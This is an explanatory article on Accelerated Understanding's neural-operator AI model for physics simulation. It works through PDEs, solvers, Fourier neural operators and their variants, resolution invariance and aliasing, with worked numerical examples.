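# Accelerated Understanding's neural-operator physics model and its five-trillion-point test

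## What was announced in August 2026 and what problem it addresses

Accelerated Understanding Inc is a San Francisco company that develops AI to simulate physical processes, such as heat spreading through a computer chip or air moving around the planet. Its founders are Anima Anandkumar, a professor of computing and mathematical sciences at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and her husband Benedikt Jenik, an AI infrastructure engineer. On August 25, 2026, they unveiled the company's AI model. It predicts how a physical situation develops in space and time, whereas a system like ChatGPT predicts the next word of a text.

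Jeffrey Dastin, in *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus*, reported the launch for Reuters after an interview with the couple. In tests, according to the company, the model handled five trillion pieces of data in a single prompt. The founders plan to start with business customers and leave a consumer product for later. (Prometheus, in the headline, is a rival venture whose backers had wanted the two of them to lead it.)

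The model uses neural operators instead of the Transformer, the neural-network design behind ChatGPT. A neural operator is a neural network that turns one function into another, for example today's temperature field into tomorrow's. Anandkumar helped pioneer the technique years before she had a company.

### Equations, grids and what they cost

Much of the physics that engineers work with takes the form of partial differential equations, or PDEs. A PDE relates how a quantity changes in space to how it changes in time. The textbook case is a metal rod with a flame under one end. Write u(x, t) for the temperature at position x and time t. Heat runs from hot to cold, so a spot on the rod warms up when the spots on either side are on average hotter than it is, and cools down when they are on average colder. In symbols:

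∂u/∂t = α ∂²u/∂x²

The left side is the rate at which the temperature at one spot changes. The second derivative on the right measures how much cooler that spot is than the average of its close neighbours, and it is negative if the spot is warmer. The constant α depends on the material, and is large for copper and small for wood. To calculate actual temperatures, one also needs the temperatures along the rod at the start and a rule for what happens at its two ends. The solution is a function that gives the temperature at every position and every later moment.

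For a plain rod a mathematician can write that function down as a formula. For air flowing past a wing nobody can, and engineers turn to a numerical solver, which is conventional software that solves a PDE approximately by arithmetic on a grid. On the rod, the solver might keep track of the temperature at a hundred points a centimetre apart, and move time forward in short steps. At each step it updates every point by the same rule:

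new = old + r × (left neighbour + right neighbour − 2 × old)

Here r is α times the time step, divided by the square of the spacing. Suppose a point is at 40 degrees, its neighbours are at 60 and 30, and r is 0.25. The new temperature is 40 + 0.25 × (60 + 30 − 80), which is 42.5 degrees. The solver does this for all hundred points, then repeats the calculation from the new temperatures until it reaches the time the engineer is interested in.

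The spacing of the points is the grid's resolution, and a coarse grid misses whatever happens between its points. Refining the grid takes much more computation. Halving both the spacing and the time step for the rod gives four times as many values to compute. In a solid block, the same halving doubles the number of points along the length, width, height and time axis, giving 16 times as many values. Halving three times, for detail eight times finer, multiplies the count by 4,096.

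The work required can be even greater. The simple rule above works on the rod only while r is at most one half. With a larger r, small errors can grow at each step until they overwhelm the answer. Since r has the square of the spacing in its denominator, halving the spacing means cutting the time step to a quarter, which in three dimensions increases the work 32-fold. Other solvers avoid this limit but do more work at each step.

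Coarse grids are often inadequate because small-scale phenomena can have large effects. Anandkumar (2026), in *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?*, an essay for the journal *Dædalus*, gives the example of clouds. Today's global climate models cannot resolve them, although clouds and other fine-scale phenomena are the biggest source of uncertainty in predictions of climate change. Resolving them with current methods would take several orders of magnitude more computing power than anyone has. She also gives a more extreme example, Schrödinger's equation, which governs matter at the atomic scale. Solving it exactly with current numerical methods for a molecule of only about a hundred electrons would take longer than the age of the universe.

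So practitioners approximate. In large eddy simulation, for instance, the solver computes the large swirls in a fluid and uses a cruder formula for the small ones. Anandkumar complains that choosing the right approximation for a given problem can take deep expertise, and that even approximate simulations are often too slow to be practical.

In a Latent Space podcast interview, *We have foundation models for language, not for physics*, she said that industrial problems begin at a few hundred grid points in each dimension, which already means hundreds of billions of values, or even a trillion. Three hundred points along each of three spatial dimensions and time make 8.1 billion locations, well short of her figure. But a fluid has five values at each location (pressure, temperature and three components of velocity), so a grid with five hundred points per dimension holds about 310 billion values.

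### Surrogate models

When a solver is slow, an engineer can run it in advance on, say, a thousand variations of a problem and train a neural network to predict each answer from its input. The network, called a surrogate model, then estimates the answer for a new variation without stepping through the calculation. For the rod, the input might be the temperatures at the start and the output the temperatures a minute later.

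Anandkumar estimates that surrogates built with neural operators run ten thousand to a million times faster than solvers, though the ratio depends a good deal on which solver is used for comparison and how accurate the answer must be. Training a surrogate also requires data from solver runs. If it takes a thousand runs, an engineer with only two hundred questions would do better to use the solver directly. For many problems, these runs are the obstacle. MIT News reported in August 2026 that solvers take so long that they limit how much data engineers can gather to test whether a plane design is safe and aerodynamic.

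A surrogate can also be relied on only for problems similar to its training examples. If those examples were all steel rods with a flame at one end, there is no particular reason to expect accurate predictions for a rod with a flame in the middle, and the training provides no information about water. The usual practice is therefore to build a new surrogate for each new problem, which Anandkumar and Jenik want to end.

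Training a network on physics is much like training it on text. The network makes a prediction, a program measures the error, and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce it. A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, with no further text between them, but a temperature field has a value at every point. A grid only samples that field, so the same state of the same rod may reach the network as a hundred numbers or ten thousand. Caltech's *Extending AI Architectures to Address Continuous Scientific Problems*, a news article on Anandkumar's research, starts from the same contrast between words and pixels, which AI developers could treat as isolated points, and the weather, which a model does best to predict by learning the continuous functions that describe the atmosphere.

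Physics data are also scarcer. Language models could be trained on web text about almost every subject, but in many areas of physics, according to Latent Space, the open datasets contain tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. That may be less of a handicap than it sounds. FourCastNet, a weather model that Anandkumar's team built on neural operators, was trained on only about fifty thousand samples, and she counts it among several cases in which a hard physical problem did not need an inordinate amount of data. She adds that the weather samples were of unusually high quality because they came from some forty years of satellite observations that scientists had already combined with physics.

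### The founders' thesis

Anandkumar described the model to Dastin as an expression of a different idea of intelligence. She said the language-centred idea has human beings in the middle, and "putting physics at the center is a nature-centric view." She makes the argument behind this slogan at length in the *Dædalus* essay.

Anandkumar argues that science is held back by the time and money it takes to test ideas in a laboratory, not by a shortage of ideas. She compares discovery to looking for a needle in a haystack, and a language model that proposes thousands of hypotheses makes the haystack bigger. An AI that could predict which ideas are likely to work would reduce the number of experiments needed. To do that, it would have to simulate the physics in detail and at every relevant scale, and she doubts that anyone can build such a model from text alone. In a TEDx talk, *AI that connects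 the digital and physical worlds*, she said more bluntly that language models "cannot attack the hard part of science, which is simulating the necessary physics."

Much of this argument holds even as language models rapidly improve, since even a flawless reasoner needs some way to find out whether a particular alloy cracks. The word "cannot" is harder to defend, because a language model can write code that runs a numerical solver. Dastin mentions that various companies already use AI that programs computers and reasons through text for semiconductor work. An AI of that sort gets its physics from the solver rather than from text, which makes the haystack objection much weaker. But every solver run still takes time and computing power. The case for a learned physics model therefore depends less on a philosophy of intelligence than on whether the model is fast and accurate enough to replace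 most of those runs. The two approaches could also be combined, with a language model querying a physics model.

The other half of the thesis is generality. Anandkumar told Dastin that one AI can handle any physics query from the business world, replacing separate mathematical models that are brittle and made to order. She had already sketched a "PDE foundation model" in February 2024, in slides for a US government advisory committee on AI (Anandkumar, 2024). Developers would first train the model on datasets from several different equations, then adjust it to particular tasks. She and Jenik started the company around the same time, in early 2024, according to Business Standard's *Anima Anandkumar bets on physical AI to solve science's hardest problems* (2026).

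In the essay, Anandkumar supports the idea by comparing it to language. Real environments combine physical systems much as complex sentences combine words and phrases. A working chip, for example, involves electric currents, heat and mechanical stress all at once. A model that had learned the parts and how they interact might then simulate combinations it was never trained on. Physics partly supports this, because energy conservation and a few other principles hold across all these fields. But fluids and electromagnetic fields have different equations, and skill with one need not carry over to the other. Anandkumar writes about the general model in the future tense. She also warns that AI that learns from data alone tends to be overconfident outside the range of its examples, and she proposes building the known laws of physics into the training. The essay does not mention Accelerated Understanding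 or its model, so it is good evidence of what the founders are aiming for but no evidence that they have achieved it.

### What the company has disclosed

The founders have told reporters little about the model itself. They say it uses neural operators and no Transformer, predicts physical phenomena in space and time, and has processed an input of five trillion pieces of data. They developed the model, and now run it, on hardware clusters supplied by computing companies. Anandkumar declined to name these companies or discuss funding. By late October 2026, she told Business Standard, the company was working on new designs with chip makers, which she also declined to name.

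Summify's *Faster Chips Designs That Don't Melt*, a machine-written summary of a video interview the founders gave to Latent Space, adds some details. These are less reliable than the ones above because such summaries can garble numbers. According to the summary, the model works in three spatial dimensions plus time, without compressing the data first. The summary puts the model's size at up to a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. It puts the training inputs at up to a trillion data points, with the model handling five trillion only in use after training. The training data included the output of numerical solvers, and training also involved checking predictions against the equations themselves. One large model trained on several areas of physics reportedly did better than equally large models trained on one area each, but the summary gives no scores for either.

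Dastin's story contains no error figures, so a reader cannot tell how close the model's predictions came to a solver's or to a measurement, in the five-trillion-point test or any other. It also does not identify the physical problem in that test, the processors, or the running time. Neural operators are a family of designs, and neither Dastin nor Business Standard specifies which member the company chose or how it altered the design. Neither cites a technical report that would answer these questions.

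Some of the successes mentioned in coverage of the company come from earlier work. Business Standard reports that weather agencies have embraced Anandkumar's AI model, which almost certainly refers to FourCastNet or a related model rather than the new one. Her slides from February 2024 already described a weather model from her team running at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The same interview mentions a medical catheter whose shape her team designed by simulation, with a hundredfold drop in bacterial contamination. That study came out in 2024, more than two years before the launch.

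## How a neural operator computes

In mathematics, an operator is a rule that turns one function into another. For example, an operator could turn the rod's current temperature profile into its profile a minute later. A neural operator learns such a rule from examples.

*Neural Operator* (Kovachki, Li and colleagues, 2021), which Anandkumar co-wrote, describes the general design. The first step, called lifting, gives the network more numbers to work with at each point. Several layers then carry information between points. The last step, called projection, turns the result back into the physical quantity the user asked for.

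### From input function to output function

Suppose the input is the temperature along the rod. At each point, a small network replaces the single temperature with a longer list of numbers, called channels. This step, called lifting, treats every point separately and by the same rule. Kovachki and colleagues used 64 channels for one-dimensional problems and 32 for two-dimensional ones. They also fed in each point's position along with its value, so that the network did not have to learn the geometry. *Neural Operators for Accelerating Scientific Simulations and Design* (Azizzadenesheli, Kovachki and colleagues, 2023) explains that lifting helps because a layer with only one number per point could express few relationships between points.

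The lifted values then pass through a stack of layers, typically four. Each layer computes

v_next(x) = σ( W v(x) + ∫ κ(x, y) v(y) dy )

Here v(x) is the list of channel values at position x as it enters the layer, and v_next(x) is the list that comes out. The matrix W, which is 64 by 64 if there are 64 channels, mixes only the channels at x. For every pair of positions, the kernel κ(x, y) supplies another matrix of the same size, which sets how much the values at y affect the result at x. The integral adds up those effects over all y. The full version also adds a constant inside the brackets. Finally, the activation function σ changes each number separately by a fixed rule, commonly by replacing negative numbers with zero and leaving positive ones alone. Training adjusts W, the kernel, and the lifting and projection networks, but not σ, which the designer chooses.

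The integral makes the network suited to physics. A PDE is local, in that the rate at which a spot on the rod warms depends only on its immediate surroundings. Over a minute, though, heat reaches that spot from much farther away, so the solution there also depends on distant points. A layer that predicts the state a minute later in one step has to connect those points, and it does so through the kernel in the integral.

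For some equations, mathematicians know the right kernel exactly. Hold both ends of a rod of length 1 at zero degrees, warm it with a heater whose strength at position y is f(y), and wait until the temperature stops changing. In suitable units, the final temperature is

u(x) = ∫ G(x, y) f(y) dy, with G(x, y) = ½(x + y − |x − y|) − xy

If all the heat enters at the midpoint, with total strength 1, the temperature is G(0.5, 0.5) = 0.25 in the middle and G(0.25, 0.5) = 0.125 a quarter of the way along. This formula is a neural-operator layer with G as its kernel and no W or σ. As a test, Kovachki and colleagues trained a single layer of this form on 1,000 examples, all with heaters whose strength varied continuously along the rod. A layer that has learned G itself, rather than just a fit to those examples, will also be accurate for a heater that switches on abruptly at some point along the rod.

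A computer replaces the integral with a sum over the grid, because it cannot integrate over infinitely many positions. For each point x, it multiplies the values at every grid point by the matching kernel matrix and by the grid spacing, then adds up the results. An ordinary neural network also computes weighted sums of its inputs, but it stores a separate weight for each pair of input and output numbers, so a finer grid would need more stored weights. A neural operator gets its weights from the function κ, so for a finer grid it evaluates the same function at more places.

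Most physics is not linear, so the model needs the activation function σ. Without it, a stack of any number of layers could represent only linear operators. In a linear problem, doubling the input doubles the output, and the response to two inputs together is the sum of the separate responses. Heat flow in a simple rod behaves this way, but turbulent air does not.

After the last layer, the projection network turns the 64 channels at each point back into one temperature, again by the same rule everywhere.

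In this plain form the method is far too slow. On a grid of N points, each layer has to add up N contributions at every point, or N² in all. A cube with 100 points along each side has a million points, so each layer would have to add up a trillion contributions. Variants of the neural operator differ mainly in how they represent the kernel, and most use a representation that avoids that sum.

### The Fourier neural operator

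The most widely used variant, the Fourier neural operator (FNO), is fast because it assumes that the kernel depends only on the displacement x − y. A hot spot then has the same effect on a point ten centimetres to its right wherever the two are. This is exactly true of heat in a uniform ring, but not of the rod with its ends held at zero, where a heater near an end has less effect than one in the middle.

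On a ring of circumference 2π, any temperature profile is a sum of waves. Wave k repeats k times around the ring, and the k = 0 term is the average temperature. For each k, the Fourier transform of a profile gives a complex number, called the coefficient, which encodes the wave's height and its shift around the ring.

Put a single wave, written e^(iky), through the integral. If the kernel depends only on displacement, substituting z = x − y gives

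∫ κ(x − y) e^(iky) dy = e^(ikx) ∫ κ(z) e^(−ikz) dz = R_k e^(ikx)

The same wave comes out, multiplied by a number R_k that does not depend on x. All the effort of comparing every point with every other reduces to one multiplication per wave. The designer can therefore drop κ altogether and let the training procedure learn the numbers R_k. Zongyi Li and colleagues proposed this in *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (2020). One layer of an FNO works as follows:

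1. Apply the Fourier transform to each channel.
2. Keep the coefficients of the lowest waves, or modes, and discard the rest.
3. Multiply the coefficients of each remaining mode by its learned weights R_k. With 64 channels, R_k is a 64-by-64 matrix of complex numbers, so this step also mixes the channels.
4. Transform back, which gives a value for every channel at every grid point.
5. Add the local term W v(x), and apply σ.

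Kovachki and colleagues kept 16 modes in their one-dimensional tests. With 64 channels, each layer has 16 × 64 × 64, or about 65,000, complex weights, whether the grid has a hundred points or a million.

Discarding the high modes keeps the number of weights finite, and Kovachki and colleagues found that it also made the model more accurate in practice. The model can still represent some fine detail, because the local term W v(x) bypasses the transform and σ creates new short waves. In their practical guide *Fourier Neural Operators Explained*, Duruisseaux, Kossaifi and Anandkumar (2025) say that users often choose the number of modes badly. Too few modes make predictions too smooth, while too many can lead the model to produce patterns that have no physical cause, a problem that gets worse when the resolution changes.

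The speed comes from the fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm in which the number of operations grows as N log N. For a million points, N log N is about 20 million (with logarithms to base 2), while N² is a trillion. These figures leave out constant factors, but no plausible constant would offset a 50,000-fold difference. The difference also increases with the size of the grid, which matters a great deal at five trillion points. The other steps take even less computation. Multiplying by R_k involves only the remaining modes, and applying W and σ takes a number of operations proportional to N. Every point also influences every other within a single layer. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025), a survey, contrasts this with conventional image-processing networks, which need many layers to connect distant points.

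The fast transform needs evenly spaced points, and it treats the domain as a ring, with the right edge joined to the left. If a rod is hot at one end and cold at the other, this creates a sudden jump where the ends join. Duruisseaux and colleagues say that FNOs can still work on non-periodic problems, contrary to common belief. A user can extend the domain with extra points, often zeros, and ignore the predictions there. The researchers say this is enough for many applications, but they recommend a smooth extension where training depends on accurate derivatives near the boundary.

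### Worked example: heat in a ring

Bend the rod into a ring of circumference 2π. Let the constant in the heat equation be 0.1. The previous section called it α, but work on neural operators usually writes ν. The starting state, in degrees above or below the average, is

u(x, 0) = sin x + 0.5 sin 3x

and the task is to find the temperature at t = 1.

The second derivative of sin kx is −k² sin kx. Under the heat equation, each wave therefore keeps its shape and shrinks at a rate of νk² times its current height. After a time t, its height has fallen by the factor exp(−νk²t). For k = 1 the factor is exp(−0.1), or about 0.905. For k = 3 it is exp(−0.9), about 0.407, which takes the height from 0.5 to 0.203. The answer is

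u(x, 1) ≈ 0.905 sin x + 0.203 sin 3x

The broad wave has lost less than a tenth of its height and the narrow one more than half. At x = π/2, where sin x is 1 and sin 3x is −1, the temperature has risen from 0.5 to 0.702 because heat flowed in from warmer regions on both sides.

A single Fourier layer can do this calculation exactly if lifting and projection are left out, W is zero, σ returns its input unchanged, and R_k = exp(−νk²t). On a grid of 64 points, the transform gives a wave of height 1 at k = 1 and one of height 0.5 at k = 3. The layer multiplies these heights by 0.905 and 0.407 and transforms back. On 1,024 points, the transform gives the same two waves with the same heights, so the same weights give the same temperatures at more points.

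Discarding high modes has almost no effect on the result here. If the starting state had also contained a wave with k = 13, its factor would have been exp(−16.9), leaving less than a ten-millionth of the wave at t = 1. Many physical processes smooth out fine detail in this way, so a few low modes can capture most of their behavior. Turbulence is harder to model, partly because it keeps regenerating fine detail.

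The step-by-step rule from the previous section, the simplest kind of solver, needs at least 21 time steps to reach t = 1 on the 64-point grid and about 5,300 on the 1,024-point grid. But engineers have long used spectral solvers, which also work on waves, and one of these would treat the ring just as the Fourier layer does. When Kovachki and colleagues generated training data for a related equation, their solver handled the heat part exactly in Fourier space. The layer in this example reproduces a classical method, with weights worked out by hand. The FNO goes further by learning the weights from data and combining such layers with σ.

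That related equation, Burgers' equation, is a simplified model of a moving fluid, and it shows why σ matters:

∂u/∂t + ½ ∂(u²)/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x²

The right side is the same as in the heat equation. The new term contains u squared. If u starts as sin x, its square is ½ − ½ cos 2x, so the fluid's motion creates a new wave that fits around the ring twice. A linear Fourier layer cannot create a new wave, because it multiplies each wave by its own weight, and any weight times zero is zero. The activation function can, because it acts on the values at the points. Cutting off the negative half of sin x, for instance, leaves a mixture of many waves. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues describe a fluid under Burgers' equation as moving energy from medium waves to short ones, where friction destroys it. An FNO suits that behaviour well because it alternates Fourier steps with activations.

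### Variants for other shapes and kinds of data

Few industrial objects are shaped like rings or boxes. The air around a car, for example, occupies an irregular region, and engineers place grid points closer together near the bodywork. The fast Fourier transform does not work on such a grid, but a graph neural operator does, because it treats the grid points as nodes of a network and links each one to its neighbours within some radius. The integral becomes an average over those neighbours, and a small neural network computes the kernel for each pair. In the workshop slides *Neural Operators*, Kossaifi (2025) describes this as integration over a local ball around each point.

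The radius is hard to choose because a small one prevents a single layer from transmitting effects from far away, while a large one pushes the number of pairs back towards N². Some designs use several graphs at once, a fine one for short distances and coarser ones for long distances. A geometry-informed neural operator, or GINO, combines graphs with Fourier layers. A graph layer first transfers the data from the irregular points to a regular grid inside the model, where Fourier layers can connect distant points with little computation. The model then converts the result back to the original geometry. Anandkumar's group has used this design for car aerodynamics. For seismic monitoring, researchers instead used graph layers for the scattered positions in space and Fourier layers for time, where measurements come at regular intervals.

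An FNO can run on a flat latitude-longitude map of the globe because the map has a regular grid, but the fast Fourier transform treats opposite edges of the map as adjacent. This is correct for the east and west edges, but it also makes the north and south poles neighbours. The spherical Fourier neural operator instead replaces sines and cosines with spherical harmonics, the natural waves on the surface of a ball. The newest version of FourCastNet uses this operator. According to Latent Space, weather models on a plain grid become unstable quickly, while those that use spherical harmonics remain stable for much longer.

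DeepONet, which a separate group introduced in 2019, instead uses two networks, called the trunk and the branch. The trunk takes a position x and returns the values of a fixed number of learned shapes at x. The branch takes the input function and returns a coefficient for each shape. The output at x is the sum of these values, each multiplied by its coefficient. In the heat example, the trunk could learn sin x and sin 3x, and the branch would return 0.905 and 0.203. *NOWS* (Eshaghi, Anitescu and colleagues, 2025) recommends DeepONet for its flexibility across different geometries, and FNOs for periodic or smooth problems.

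The original DeepONet requires the input at the same positions every time, although later versions remove that restriction. Kovachki and colleagues point out the deeper limitation that every prediction is a mixture of the same shapes. If a flow carries a sharp front, the front may end up anywhere, so the model needs a great many shapes to cover all the possible positions.

### Attention as a neural operator

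The Transformer is built around an operation called attention. For each word in a sentence, attention computes how relevant every other word is, then averages all the words, weighted by relevance. This is roughly what an integral layer does. A sentence is like a function that assigns a word to each position, the weights correspond to the kernel, and the average corresponds to the integral.

Kovachki and colleagues made the comparison exact. In the layer formula above, the kernel depends on the positions x and y. They let it depend on the values at those positions instead, with a weight proportional to

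exp( ⟨A v(x), B v(y)⟩ / √m )

A and B are learned matrices, the angle brackets mean multiplying two lists of m numbers entry by entry and adding the products, and the weights are scaled to give an average. On a grid, this layer becomes the standard attention formula. Attention is therefore a special case of a neural-operator layer in which the kernel changes with the input. Such a kernel can be useful in physics too, because how strongly the air over one town affects the weather in another, for example, depends on the wind, which is part of the input.

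Accelerated Understanding chose neural operators over the Transformer, but the two are related, and the practical difference is how much computation they need. Standard attention compares every point with every other, so its computation grows as N². An FNO avoids this by assuming a kernel that depends only on the displacement between points. Anandkumar told Latent Space that a Transformer is out of the question for a physics problem of industrial size because "all of the world's compute will not be enough."

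She is right about standard attention, but researchers have developed forms that need less computation. One of them, the adaptive Fourier neural operator, mixes information between points with Fourier transforms instead of pairwise comparisons, and Kovachki and colleagues list it among efficient attention mechanisms. The original FourCastNet, one of the best-known successes of neural operators, used this design, which belongs to both families. Image Transformers usually reduce the work in another way, by cutting a picture into fixed-size patches and comparing those, but this ties the model to one resolution, so it no longer counts as a neural operator. In 2023, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues still considered it an open problem to make attention-based operators both scalable and expressive.

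Attention-based operators perform well on small problems. In *Can Data-Driven Dynamics Reveal Hidden Physics?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained five designs to predict a spreading wave. An exact formula gives how much each part of the wave's starting state should influence each part of the result, so they could compare what each model had learned with the correct pattern. An attention-based model and a convolutional one, a design adapted from image processing, learned that pattern well. DeepONet did not, and the FNO fell in between, with traces of influence from places that should have had none. Yet the FNO's predictions had a lower error than the attention-based model's, 2.77% against 3.00%. One test on one equation does not settle which design is better, but it shows that a model can predict more accurately than another even when it has learned the physics less faithfully.

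### The approximation theorem and its limits

Kovachki and colleagues also proved a universal approximation theorem. Take any continuous operator, meaning one for which small enough changes in the input make only small changes in the output. Choose a compact set of inputs K and an error tolerance ε, as small as you like. Then some neural operator 𝒢 stays within the tolerance of the true operator 𝒢† for every input a in the set:

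sup over a in K of ‖𝒢†(a) − 𝒢(a)‖ ≤ ε

The double bars denote the size of the difference between two functions, and "sup" means the worst case. Roughly speaking, a set is compact if, for any chosen tolerance, a finite number of examples can come within that tolerance of everything in the set. One example is the set of all temperature profiles that stay between 0 and 100 degrees and change by at most 10 degrees per centimetre. The set of all possible temperature profiles is not compact.

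The theorem means that for any continuous law connecting today's field to tomorrow's, there is a choice of size and weights that will reproduce it as closely as desired, over a suitable range of inputs. It gives no practical limit on how large the network must be, and the paper notes that the number of parameters can grow faster than exponentially as the tolerance shrinks. Nor does it establish how many training examples are necessary, which the paper calls a challenging open problem. Training might also fail to find the right weights even if they exist, and the theorem provides no assurance about inputs outside K.

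The networks in the proof also differ from those that people use. The proof covers a simplified version without lifting, projection or the local term W, even though the authors found all three helpful in practice. It does not apply to FNOs, which needed a separate proof in 2021. Mathematicians proved a similar theorem for ordinary neural networks with fixed-size inputs in 1989, and an early version for operators in 1995. Approximation power alone therefore does little to explain why one design performs better than another.

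In the same paper, Kovachki and colleagues trained neural operators to predict two-dimensional fluid flow. The error was below 1% at a Reynolds number of 20, where the flow is slow and orderly, and 8% at 200, where the motion is more complicated. In principle a better network exists for the harder flow, but the theorem doesn't provide a method for finding it.

One response, used by Eshaghi and colleagues, is to treat a neural operator's prediction only as the starting guess for a conventional numerical solver. The solver corrects the guess repeatedly until it reaches the required accuracy, so a poor guess takes longer to correct but does not make the result less accurate. In their tests, this cut computing time by up to 90%. However, it loses much of a surrogate model's speed advantage because the solver still has to run.

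### Changes since 2020 and the company's choice

The term "neural operator" dates from 2020. Li, Kovachki, Anandkumar and their colleagues published the graph version in March of that year and the FNO in October. The core of the FNO has barely changed since. *Tackling multiphysics problems via finite element-guided physics-informed operator learning* (2026) still describes a layer with a Fourier transform, learned weights on a limited set of modes, a local term and an activation.

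The parts around that core have changed more. Designers now usually prefer smooth activation functions to ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, because its sharp corner fits poorly with smooth physical fields. Duruisseaux and colleagues describe a modern Fourier layer that also includes a small network that mixes the channels at each point, and connections that carry values past a step unchanged. Some versions add local kernels to capture detail that the low modes miss.

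Another change reduces the storage needed for the weights. Keeping 12 modes in each of four dimensions (three of space and one of time) requires 12⁴, or 20,736, separate matrices R_k. With 32 channels, that comes to about 21 million complex weights in every layer. Tensorized FNOs store these weights as products of much smaller arrays.

Early neural operators were mostly invented separately. Most recently, *Principled Approaches for Extending Neural Architectures to Function Spaces for Operator Learning* (2025) gives rules for converting existing networks, such as those for images, into neural operators. "You can take what researchers have already done," Anandkumar told Caltech. This approach makes neural operators still less distinct from the rest of deep learning.

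Accelerated Understanding has not said which variant of neural operator it uses. Dastin's phrase "a more generally capable form of neural operator" is the closest to a hint. The size of the five-trillion-point test makes standard attention across all points very unlikely, but it is compatible with Fourier layers, multi-level graphs, forms of attention that need less computation, or some combination. If the machine-written interview summary is right that the model has up to a trillion parameters, it is also more than ten thousand times larger than a four-layer network of the kind just described. A textbook FNO therefore illustrates the principles behind the company's model but probably differs from it considerably in the details.

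## Using one trained model at different resolutions

A neural operator's weights are not tied to the points of a grid, so a user can train a model on one grid and run it on another, as in the heat example. Ordinary neural networks do not reliably allow this. Researchers call it zero-shot super-resolution when a model runs, without retraining, on a grid finer than any in its training data.

In slides on chip design, Anandkumar summed up the promise as "One AI model for any discretization: no re-training." In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* interview, she compared ordinary networks to raster images, which have a fixed number of pixels and blur when someone zooms in, and neural operators to vector graphics, which store shapes and stay sharp at any zoom.

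An engineer designing a heat sink could use one trained model to try thousands of shapes on a coarse grid, which takes little computation, and then run the best few on a fine grid to look for hot spots. With fixed-resolution surrogates, the engineer would need a separate model for each grid, trained on solver runs at that resolution. Accelerated Understanding also wants its model to answer queries larger than any training example, as it reportedly did in the five-trillion-point test.

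### Making a layer work on any grid

Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, illustrate the usual problem with changing resolution. Each layer slides a small filter along the grid, combining each point with, say, its two neighbours. If the points on a rod are a centimetre apart, the filter spans two centimetres. On a grid ten times finer it spans two millimetres, so the same weights combine temperatures from much closer together. On still finer grids, the layer comes close to treating each point on its own.

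*Principled Approaches for Extending Neural Architectures to Function Spaces for Operator Learning*, by researchers at Caltech and the chip maker NVIDIA, gives a method for fixing this. The developer works out which continuous operation a layer approximates, then writes a version of that operation that works on any grid. For a convolution, this means setting the filter's width in centimetres instead of grid points and turning its list of weights into a function, for instance by interpolating between them. A finer grid then has more points under the filter, so each must count for less. The new layer therefore multiplies each value by the length, area or volume that its point represents, called a quadrature weight.

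Quadrature weights matter most on uneven grids. Suppose an engineer puts 90 of 100 grid points in the hottest tenth of a rod. A plain average over the points would be close to the temperature of that tenth, and would change whenever the engineer moved some points. Weighting each point by the length of rod it represents keeps the average close to the true average for the whole rod.

Similar changes turn a graph network into a graph neural operator. They also work for attention, where values that represent larger regions get more weight. Activation functions need no conversion because they act on each point separately, but this also causes problems.

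A model built from such layers is discretisation invariant. Take a series of ever finer grids and a compact set K of input functions, as in the approximation theorem. The model 𝒢 is discretisation invariant if

sup over a in K of ‖𝒢(a sampled on grid n) − 𝒢(a)‖ → 0 as n grows

The definition requires the model's answers to approach a single limit as the grid gets finer. The Caltech and NVIDIA researchers prefer the term "discretisation convergence", since the answers on any two grids still differ somewhat. The definition does not require accuracy, so a model that predicted 20 degrees everywhere, whatever the input, would satisfy it.

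To test accuracy, the researchers trained several designs on 10,000 examples of two-dimensional fluid flow, all on a 128 × 128 grid. The models had to predict a fluid's swirling motion from the force that stirred it. An FNO had about the same error on coarser and finer grids as on the training grid. A U-Net, which is a widely used convolutional network, and an image Transformer did well only at 128 × 128. Interpolating the U-Net's filters helped, but sizeable errors remained because the filters were coarse.

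Caltech mentioned a second test in its August 2026 report on the paper's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The test covered flow through porous materials, and neural operators again kept their accuracy at unfamiliar resolutions. However, the researchers acknowledge that a network designed for one resolution sometimes outperforms a neural operator at that resolution.

### Aliasing

A grid can only represent waves that are long enough. On a ring with N evenly spaced points, the limit is about N/2 cycles around the ring. A shorter wave has the same values at the grid points as some longer wave, so those values are not enough to distinguish the two. This effect, called aliasing, also makes wheels in films appear to turn slowly or backwards.

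On a ring of circumference 2π with 8 evenly spaced points starting at x = 0, sin x and the much shorter wave sin 9x have the same values at every point. From one point to the next, sin x goes through an eighth of a cycle, while sin 9x goes through one whole cycle and then an eighth.

Even if the input contains no such short waves, an activation function can create them. Suppose the input is sin 3x, which 8 points can represent, and the activation function squares it. (Squaring is not a common choice, but it makes the arithmetic easy.) The correct result is

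sin² 3x = ½ − ½ cos 6x

A grid of 8 points is too coarse to represent six cycles. At those points, cos 6x takes the values 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, and so does cos 2x. The next Fourier transform therefore gives a wave with k = 2 instead of k = 6.

The next layer then applies the wrong weight. With the weights from the heat example, it multiplies waves with k = 2 by 0.670 and waves with k = 6 by 0.027, and leaves the average unchanged. On 8 points the result is ½ − 0.335 cos 2x, which is 0.165 at x = 0. On 16 points, which can represent cos 6x, the same model and input give ½ − 0.014 cos 6x, which is 0.486 at x = 0, almost three times as large. The answer stays at 0.486 on 32 or 1,024 points, so these layers are discretisation invariant even though their answer on 8 points is far off.

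Aliasing can also make the model less accurate on a finer grid. If a developer trains the model on 8 points, training picks weights that give good answers with the aliased wave included. On 16 points that wave is gone, so the same weights give worse answers.

*Representation Equivalent Neural Operators* (Bartolucci, de Bézenac and colleagues, 2023) proposes a stricter standard than discretisation invariance. A model is representation-equivalent if its computations on any two grids match exactly, provided both grids are fine enough for the functions involved. An FNO's lifting, projection and Fourier steps meet this standard, but its activation functions generally do not. Squaring a function at most doubles its highest frequency, so a grid twice as fine can capture the output. ReLU's sharp corner creates frequencies with no upper limit, so no grid can capture them all, although the highest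 ones are weak.

To see the effect in practice, the researchers trained models on functions with at most 30 cycles, which 61 points capture completely, so finer grids added no information. The outputs of an FNO and a convolutional network still changed on finer grids. The outputs of a convolutional neural operator (CNO), which filters out the short waves created by its activation functions, stayed the same on finer grids but changed on grids with fewer than 61 points.

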